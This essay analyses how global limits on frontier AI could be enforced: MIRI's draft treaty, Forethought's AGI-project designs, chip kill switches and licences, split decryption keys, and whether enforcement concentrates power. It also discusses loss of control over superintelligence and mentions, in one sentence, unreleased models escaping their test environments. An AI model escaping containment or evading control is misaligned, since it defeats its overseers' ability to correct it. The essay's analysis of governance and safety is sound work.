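More members would make collusion harder, but they could also stop the Council from enforcing the limits. Suppose each member has an independent 90% chance of approving a justified action. If everyone had to agree, a council of two would approve it 81% of the time, a council of five 59% and a council of ten only 35%. If the council of ten needed only seven votes, it would approve the action about 99% of the time. A larger council could therefore require unanimity to loosen the limits but only a supermajority to enforce them. The United States and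 China would dislike this because the other members could vote to punish them.

Co-enforcement may also weaken over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares its proposal to wartime coalitions between enemies, such as China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan and resumed it after Japan's defeat. It accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. Unlike an invading army, superintelligence would stay out of sight if the ban succeeded, and after twenty quiet years the two enforcers might doubt that the danger had ever been real.

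### Inspecting the enforcer on equal terms

A superpower has admitted its rival's inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, for thirteen years, while Americans watched a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. The United States accepted this because it wanted access to Votkinsk, which Moscow could have refused.

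The United States has been less open to inspection when it had less to gain. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory at short notice. When Congress passed the law to carry out the convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years.

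MIRI borrows the challenge inspection from the chemical weapons treaty but changes the voting rule. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, it goes ahead only if every Council member agrees, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Both countries could still use their spies, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. Brazil or Indonesia would have much less information. Restoring the older voting rule would remove the veto, but an enforcer could still refuse to let inspectors in.

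The draft also caps challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country. The cap protects small states from harassment, but twenty inspections aren't many for a country with as many data centres as the United States. The draft's whistleblower protections may do more to expose a cheating enforcer. Members must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and employers can't use confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers. An American engineer who knew of a secret training run could take the evidence to Canada, if Canada was willing to anger the United States.

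### Shutdown controls in several hands

Inspectors can only report a violation, and the enforcer can respond by leaving the treaty. A state that left MIRI's agreement would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A small country might comply under pressure, but nobody could compel the United States. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest optional controls that would let other governments shut off the chips.

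One option is a kill switch, which disables a chip when it receives a coded signal, but the enforcer might defeat it by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks. With a licence, the chip stops unless several governments keep renewing their approval, so disconnecting it would eventually shut it down. Scher and colleagues also suggest putting important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner broke away.

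Chip locks strong enough to bind the enforcer don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues think the security features on current chips would probably not withstand a determined government. The enforcer could also keep its old, unlocked chips, make new ones without locks, or keep a secret way around the locks if its own companies designed them. Unlocked chips might soon be a small fraction of the world's total, but an enforcer with enough of them could still train a forbidden model.

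Multi-sovereign deterrence, a design proposed in 2026, depends on shared shutdown controls. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute into a few closely watched sites and develop AI there. Its early structure would resemble that of the European Union's forerunner, the European Coal and Steel Community, which had a strong executive that a parliamentary assembly could dismiss. The organisation would punish violators by cutting off their access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute.

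The member states would have a separate off switch that worked even if the organisation opposed its use. Perhaps 30% of them acting together could use it, so any six members of a twenty-member body could stop a project. If that failed, a state could bomb the data centres, which would be built in remote places so that an attack would kill few people.

With a threshold that low, a majority couldn't shield a dangerous project, but any six members could shut down AI that the rest depended on, perhaps to win an unrelated concession. A higher threshold would make such blackmail harder, but an offender would need fewer allies to escape. The design's biggest problem is that it puts most of the world's frontier compute and its best AI in one organisation, making it an enormous prize for anyone who could capture it. The design's last safeguard is a preventive attack, which few countries could carry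 out against a site on American or Chinese soil.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving control to fewer countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would found a joint project to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Other countries, including China, could join, and members would need the project's permission to train any model above 10^27 FLOP. In effect, the founders would together enforce a limit that did not apply to their own project.

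Votes would follow investment, with 52% going to the United States and 15% to the other eight founders combined. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

These rules could stop the United States from doing some things, but nobody could use them to punish it. Enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself. Its share of the votes might also grow, because companies can buy equity but get no votes with it. If companies bought all 23% offered to newcomers and nobody else received the votes attached to it, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, just over two-thirds. Only the need for the founders' consent would then restrain it on major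 decisions.

Forethought also proposes physical controls in case the United States seizes the data centres after the project creates AGI. Half the compute would be in other founding countries, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights.

Cryptographers have known how to split a key like this since 1979. It takes two points to determine a straight line, and six to determine a curve described by a polynomial of degree five. The founders could set the key as the height at which such a curve crosses the vertical axis, then give each country a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six countries could combine their points to work out the curve and find the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

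Splitting the key protects a model only while it is stored. To use the model, the founders have to unlock it and run copies in data centres, half of which would be on American territory. Special chips might keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but whoever controlled a data centre could still try to keep the model running for their own purposes. The other founders would have to notice and press their kill switches before American technicians disabled the switches.

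### Expiry dates and renegotiation

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave the American company Comsat about 61% of the votes and the job of running the system. The agreement required members to negotiate a permanent replacement, which took effect in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40%. Comsat later lost its management role too.

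So a dominant country has given up its majority on schedule. But its partners had some bargaining power, because European countries were planning their own satellites and the network was worth little without foreign customers.

The AGI project's initial rules would also be temporary, ending five years after it achieved AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Forethought wants each country's voting weight fixed until then. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much say per person as the United States. Fixed weights would grow outdated, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

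But five years may be much too long. Forethought itself thinks the first AGI project could become a world government. The partners might have nothing left to bargain with by the time the temporary rules expired.

Countries can also bargain away an expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for twenty-five years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, in return for commitments that included completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Governments finished that treaty the next year, but it has never taken effect. The countries without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse.

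MIRI's draft treaty has no expiry date, with good reason, because limits that expired on a known day would encourage everyone to prepare to race once they ended. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council can change the text. A safer arrangement would keep the limits in force until members changed them, but end the enforcer's special powers on a set date unless the other members voted to renew them. If chip licences lapsed on the same date, the deadline would be harder to ignore.

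### Guaranteed shares of the benefits

Countries that expect to gain from an enforcer's AI have less reason to resist it. Forethought worries that a country facing a possible world government might otherwise steal the project's models, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. Its proposal therefore reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, meaning those that haven't trained forbidden models or attacked members. Half of that equity would be split equally among them and half in proportion to population. They could also buy access to some of the project's models.

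Suppose 190 countries qualified and the project made a profit of $10 trillion a year. Indonesia, with about 3.5% of the world's people, would receive roughly $20 billion, or $70 per person. The United States would receive $5.2 trillion, or about $15,000 per person, although it would have paid for more than half the project. Indonesia's share would be a little over 1% of its present national income, which is worth having but might not be enough to make Indonesians feel that the project was partly theirs.

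An enforcer far enough ahead could stop paying. In ordinary trade, each side can retaliate by withholding something the other wants. If AI did nearly all the work and the enforcer controlled it, Indonesia would have nothing to withhold. Forethought's promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty has the same weakness. The project could make its promises more believable by handing over things that are harder to take back, such as data centres on the recipients' territory or several years' payments in advance. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could take those back too, so guaranteed shares work best for keeping the peace before any state gains such an advantage.

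### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to offer the loser anything. Before then, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

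A simple model shows how the room for a deal shrinks. Suppose the winner takes everything, and each country values a share s of the world at √s, so that going from nothing to a quarter is worth as much as going from a quarter to the whole. If the United States has a probability p of winning, racing is worth p to it, and it would accept any guaranteed share larger than p². China would accept any share larger than (1 − p)². The part left over for bargaining is

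1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

If the United States has a 50% chance of winning, half the world is left to bargain over. That share falls to 32% at an 80% chance, to under 10% at 95%, and to zero when the winner is certain.

China would also have to believe the promise. With a 20% chance of winning, it would prefer a guaranteed fifth to racing. But if a broken promise would leave it with nothing, it would accept only if it thought Washington was more than about 45% likely to keep its word. The model's assumptions about what governments want may also be too optimistic. A fifth of the world's wealth would make any country rich, but China might not feel safe with a fifth of the world's military power if a rival had the rest.

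Institutions also take time to build. The European Coal and Steel Community was quick by diplomatic standards and had only six members, all fairly friendly by then, yet more than two years passed between the French proposal in May 1950 and the opening of its executive in August 1952. A similar delay would be four times as long as the estimated six-month gap between American and Chinese AI developers. Chip locks would take even longer to spread, because manufacturers would have to design them and build them into new chips, and the old chips would have to wear out.

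Acting early is difficult because governments may not yet think the matter important. Forethought expects an international project to be more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon start improving itself very rapidly. By then they may also have a good idea of who is ahead. A government that doubts superintelligence will ever exist should see little downside in promising to share it, so such promises might be fairly easy to get now, though governments could break them just as easily later. Foreign inspectors and locked chips would be harder to get rid of, but a sceptical government has little reason to accept them because they require spending money and giving up secrecy from the start.

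## Whether enforcement produces the concentration of power it was meant to prevent

One reason to limit frontier AI is to stop anyone from using it to dominate everyone else. If nothing can reliably bind the enforcer, the limits could lead to the same result. The argument has three premises:

1. AI limits work worldwide only if someone has overwhelming power to enforce them.
2. Nobody can bind a holder of overwhelming power.
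3. A holder of unbound power will use it to dominate others.

If all three are true, effective limits lead to domination. People sometimes mean different things by this argument, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

| Version | Claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | Effective limits always end in domination | One plausible case in which they don't |
| Tendency | Effective limits make domination more likely | Evidence that a world without limits is at least as likely to end that way |
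| Conditional | Effective limits lead to domination if the enforcer keeps advanced AI for itself | Evidence that keeping advanced AI makes little difference |

### Whether limits need overwhelming power

The researcher Matthew Barnett defends something like the first premise in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He points out that governments have tried several times to get rid of tax havens and failed, because a country gains so much by being one. A country that broke a ban on advanced AI might gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He therefore thinks a long ban would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

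Unlike a tax haven, a state that races to build frontier AI risks killing its own citizens. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares what a state can expect from racing and from a moratorium, and finds that the better choice depends mainly on how bad the state thinks losing control of AI would be. If the state thinks it would be bad enough, stopping is in its own interest, provided that others stop too.

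*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of a country that thinks humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. As in RAND's games with a common danger, the country does better by rushing if its rival will rush, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Suppose the country values a world order that it leads at 1, a shared order at s, and extinction at 0. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9s, so the country prefers mutual restraint if s is above about 0.56. To hold back, it needs some assurance that its rival will too, but nobody has to overpower it.

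This doesn't help with a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, since it will rush regardless of what others do. Someone would have to coerce it, and doing so reliably would require much greater strength, but several states could hold that strength jointly. The United States and China together could cut off almost any third country's supply of chips, although neither could safely force the other to stop. The first premise is therefore plausible if "someone" can be a coalition, and much weaker if it has to be a single state.

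### Whether overwhelming power can be bound

The second premise is true of a hegemon by definition, since no other state can compel a hegemon to obey. It is less clearly true of an enforcer that can overpower Malaysia but not China. The constraints that might bind an enforcer, such as equal inspection and shared shutdown controls, work only if some other state can still hurt it.

It also matters whether the enforcer controls AI itself or only decides whether others may develop it. Carlsmith observes that America's aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and that a domestic AI regulator could likewise say "stop" or "go" without controlling the AI. He finds regulation and control much harder to separate between countries, because there is no neutral third party. An American laboratory that wants to train a more capable model may have to reveal its methods to an international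 body to show that the model is safe. Washington would expect any Chinese staff there to pass those methods on. The two countries could pool their secrets, which would probably push them towards a single project. Or one country could approve its own models and nobody else's, which would make it an exempt enforcer.

A ban that approves nothing above its ceiling avoids this problem, because nobody has to judge a new frontier model. Carlsmith still wants a way to approve further development, partly because he thinks safety researchers need to work on real AI systems. MIRI's ban would eventually face the same problem. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, and somebody would have to run that project.

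### Whether unbound power leads to domination

American restraint during the nuclear monopoly counts against the third premise, but the monopoly lasted only four years, under one president, and the early arsenal was small. AI limits might last for decades, which would give many more leaders a chance to abuse them. If each leader of the enforcing state had a 2% chance of trying to use its position to dominate other countries, the chance that at least one of eight leaders would try over fifty years would be about 15%. With a 10% chance for each leader, the total would be about 57%.

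An enforcer that tried to expand its power wouldn't necessarily succeed. With a chip register, inspectors and the AI of 2026, it could bully countries that depend on its suppliers, but it couldn't safely invade a nuclear power or replace all the officials who might disobey. If it had spent ten years building better AI while no one else improved theirs, it might be able to do both.

The claim that enforcement inevitably concentrates power goes too far, because two rivals could enforce a ban together, at least for a while, without either dominating the other. The strongest version of the claim is that enforcement concentrates power when the enforcer has exclusive access to advanced AI, because that access makes the enforcer both harder to constrain and more capable of domination. Judging whether enforcement tends to concentrate power requires an estimate of what would happen without it, and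 people disagree most about that estimate.

### The tyranny objection to a pause

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose thought governments were unlikely ever to establish a global pause that worked. If they did, she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny so much that the pause would do more harm than good. She counted such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe, the same category as extinction.

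Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by considering costs. Using one estimate of the human brain's computation, he argues that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling MIRI later chose. That much computing cost roughly $1 million in 2023. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more people could afford a forbidden training run, and he thinks stopping them all for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He calls this conclusion uncertain and says he would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that it was.

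The economist Bryan Caplan had described the general danger fifteen years earlier in a book chapter, *The Totalitarian Threat*. In passages he quoted on the economics site Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He was particularly worried that exaggerated fears of some other doom would become the excuse for creating such a government.

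Caplan's estimate is, as he says, a guess, and not a very alarming one. Spread evenly, it comes to about half a percentage point per century, and it did not worry him much. It also covers only an extreme outcome, so it is little help in judging the risk of milder kinds of domination. He mainly warns that people who are frightened enough of one catastrophe may not look closely at the powers they are creating to prevent it.

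### The vulnerable-world argument

In 2019 Bostrom gave a reason why the world might need such powers anyway. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but somebody may one day draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains such a ball.

Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and didn't care about being punished, there would be about 8,000 such people. Deterrence wouldn't stop them, and neither would censorship once the method was known. Governments would have to catch nearly all of them before they acted. If some governments refused, or wanted to use the technology themselves, someone would need the power to overrule them.

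Bostrom imagined a form of policing in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyze the recordings, and officers would intervene when it flagged something suspicious. He calculated that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also wrote that one superpower could, in theory, prevent such a catastrophe by becoming dominant and imposing a scheme on everyone else.

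He did not recommend this. He listed serious dangers, including that surveillance would help despots survive rebellion. A world government captured by a bad ideology might also end political progress, because it could forbid any experiment that revealed a better way to live. He offered no view on whether the benefits outweighed these dangers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that they don't, and that empowering a global government would probably raise the total risk of existential catastrophe.

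Bostrom also gave a reason to prepare early. A surveillance system takes years to build, and a black ball might give only days of warning. A system designed carefully in a calm period, with several independent bodies that must all agree before anyone can see the data, could even lower the risk of tyranny if it prevented a worse system from being set up in a panic. But anyone who later seizes the state could also use a system kept on standby.

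Training frontier AI still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few factories, so inspectors can monitor data centres rather than homes. That makes it different, for now, from the easily made bomb in the vulnerable-world argument. The argument supports the kind of policing that a particular danger requires, and AI limits currently require far less than surveillance tags on everyone. They could require more as training gets cheaper.

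### What each side compares enforcement with

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the powers in their treaty, which centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers, but they argue that the present course carries "far greater" authoritarian risk. They expect that a private company would probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government help but with very little public oversight. If it could be controlled, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. The number is only illustrative, but the worry is reasonable, because a race would also leave someone in control of the winning system.

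The reply fits awkwardly with the rest of MIRI's view. A few people could use a superintelligence to rule the world only if it obeyed them, and MIRI thinks it most likely would not. If the chance of losing control of it were 90%, the chance of a dictatorship that depended on controlling it could be at most 10%. So on MIRI's assumptions, preventing extinction is a much better reason for the treaty than preventing tyranny.

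*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Peter Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI paper, was also more cautious. It rated four possible futures by how much of each risk they carried, including "bad lock-in," its term for harmful values or conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated global halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
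| American project to build advanced AI and control everyone else's | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, roughly as in 2025 | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rivals restrained by threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They rate the risk of lock-in the same for the halt and light regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that the present course is far worse. The two are easier to reconcile if light regulation doesn't last. Barnett and Scher expect governments to take more control as AI becomes strategically important, and they rate the risk of lock-in as high for an American national project. Such a project is close to an enforcer exempt from its own limits, since it races ahead and then polices the rest of the world. So MIRI's researchers, who favour strict limits, share much of their critics' fear that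 the wrong power would enforce them.

Belrose and Matthew Barnett compared enforcement with a much better alternative than a race that ends in superintelligence. Both thought in 2023 that existing methods were making AI fairly well behaved. Belrose expected progress to be gradual by default, with each new system only modestly more powerful than the last. Barnett expected most advanced AI to be more ethical than most people, and ordinary regulation to deal with much of the rest. In that world, a global enforcer would be the most frightening thing. They wrote three years before unreleased models escaped from their test environments, so their view of the alternative needs more defence now than it did then.

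MIRI tends to compare a dangerous race with a treaty that two rivals enforce faithfully. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* examines what winning the race might mean. A state that gained a decisive advantage could turn a world of independent countries into a hierarchy, and an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. A race can therefore lead to the same concentration of power as enforcement by a single state that exempts itself from the limits.

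Carlsmith doesn't settle whether restraint would concentrate power or help prevent it. He accepts that ordinary AI development may concentrate power, and that restraint could give countries time to protect their checks and balances. But concentration of power is also his most prominent worry about restraint. It troubles him most in plans where one country or coalition, even a democratic one, imposes the limits through AI-powered military dominance.

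### An invented comparison of two risks

Made-up numbers can help show where people disagree. Suppose the world will have an unrestrained AI race, a dominant power that limits everyone but itself, or an enforcer bound by the same limits as everyone else. Suppose also that each can end in a loss of control over AI or in an extreme concentration of power, but not both.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of losing control | Chance of extreme power concentration | Expected harm |
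|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 20% | 0.20 + 0.20w |
| Exempt hegemon | 5% | 45% | 0.05 + 0.45w |
| Bound enforcer | 8% | 12% | 0.08 + 0.12w |

Losing control counts as a harm of 1, and w is how bad extreme power concentration is by comparison. If w is 0.5, it is half as bad. The exempt hegemon does better than the race when

0.05 + 0.45w < 0.20 + 0.20w

which means that w must be below 0.6. The bound enforcer does better than the exempt hegemon when

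0.08 + 0.12w < 0.05 + 0.45w

which means that w must be above 1/11, or about 0.09. It beats the race whatever w is, because both of its risks are lower. Only someone who thinks that losing control is more than eleven times as bad as a global dictatorship should prefer the exempt hegemon to the bound enforcer.

The right value of w is partly an ethical question, and a single number has to cover every kind of ruler who might emerge. Extinction would leave no one alive, whereas people under a dictatorship might still have good lives, especially if AI made goods so cheap that a ruler could easily make everyone rich. That suggests a value below 1. But a ruler with no rivals might also be cruel, or might stop anyone from correcting a terrible mistake for thousands of years, and then w could be close to 1 or even above it.

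The result also depends heavily on the race's chance of concentrating power, so two people who agree about how dangerous the hegemon is could still disagree about whether to accept it. If that chance were 40% instead of 20%, as someone persuaded by MIRI's reply might think, the exempt hegemon would do better at any w below 3. If it were 10%, as an optimist about competition might think, the hegemon would do better only at w below about 0.43.

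The 5% figure for the exempt hegemon assumes that a state without competitors would be careful. It might instead be overconfident, or hurry because it feared a hidden laboratory. If its chance of losing control were also 20%, anyone who thought concentrated power at all bad would consider the exempt hegemon worse than the race.

It is unclear from the numbers whether a bound enforcer is available, because a government might sign a treaty that binds it and later exempt itself. Let q be the chance that the enforcer stays bound. If w is 1, attempting bound enforcement has an expected harm of 0.20q + 0.50(1 − q), against 0.40 for the race, so the attempt is worthwhile only if q is above one third. If w is 2, q has to be above about 56%, so someone who fears tyranny more needs to be surer that the constraints will hold.

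The table also leaves out war, misuse by terrorists and the delayed benefits of AI. None of its percentages comes from data, and there is no record of earlier superintelligences or global AI enforcers to base them on.

### How the length of the limits changes the answer

The longer a limit lasts, the more policing it needs. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor will shrink at the same rate. The threshold of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and within three years inspectors would have to monitor single chips. Eventually home computers would matter too, but MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor them and thinks it would be wrong to try.

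MIRI's research ban is meant to slow gains in efficiency. If it cut them to 20% a year, it would be about fifteen years before inspectors had to monitor single chips. The ban would require closer supervision of scientists, which Scher and colleagues think is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Carlsmith is more worried. He says the surveillance needed to rule out secret research with high confidence would soon become "extremely scary". He thinks a large coalition could probably enforce limits on compute for at least a few years, but he has serious doubts that it could do so for decades.

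Temporary limits can last much longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor. Matthew Barnett, who uses this example, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He expects extensions partly because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe.

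The benefits of waiting probably shrink over time, since researchers will solve the easier safety problems first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of losing control starts at 20% and halves for every three years the limits last, while each year of enforcement adds one percentage point to the risk of extreme power concentration. The first year lowers the risk of losing control by about four points, the seventh by about one, and the eighth by only 0.8. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should therefore end the limits after seven years, or after ten if they think power concentration is half as bad.

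Bostrom's more recent *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) favours an even shorter delay. It considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die before superintelligence could extend their lives. Under many assumptions, it recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. It also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. He calculates that another year of an ideal pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from uncontrolled AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. An ideal pause has no enforcer who might abuse it, so a real pause would have to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile.

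Ending the limits is also dangerous, because if chips kept improving during a ban and everyone could suddenly use them for training, AI might leap ahead. Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum could buy had been doubling every two and a half years, a sixteenfold increase in ten years. Whoever owned the most chips would benefit most, and that would often be the enforcer. The enforcer could cite this danger as a reason to keep the limits, and other countries might reluctantly agree.

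### Whether anyone could reverse it

Past totalitarian governments didn't last very long. In a 2005 Econlib preview of his chapter, Caplan noted that Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asked whether such governments are bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky.

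His answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian government lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. A government that doesn't want to fall behind freer countries has to let future leaders learn from them, which may weaken those leaders' belief. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with. He therefore thought the greatest political danger was a move towards world government, and the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem.

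An enforcer exempt from its own limits might escape both competition from rivals and the problem of succession. It would have closed its rivals' laboratories, and an obedient superintelligence could keep carrying out a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. If the ban actually bound the enforcer, the problem of succession would remain, and if two rivals enforced the ban together, each would still have to keep up with the other. Such limits might be oppressive for a time, but people would have a better chance of getting rid of them.

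Recovery might be incomplete. Matthew Barnett suggests that a police state built for AI could leave distrust and corruption behind, noting that people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the west decades after reunification. But a difference in voting is a fairly mild legacy, and much easier to live with than a government nobody can remove.

The earlier comparison changes if domination can be reversed. Suppose permanent domination is as bad as losing control and counts as 1, while domination that ends within a generation counts as 0.1. If half of all cases end that soon, the average w is 0.55, and the exempt hegemon looks slightly better than the race. But domination by a state with the only advanced AI would be the hardest kind to end. If it were always permanent, while half the cases of domination after a race were temporary, the expected harm would be 0.31 for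 the race and 0.50 for the exempt hegemon.
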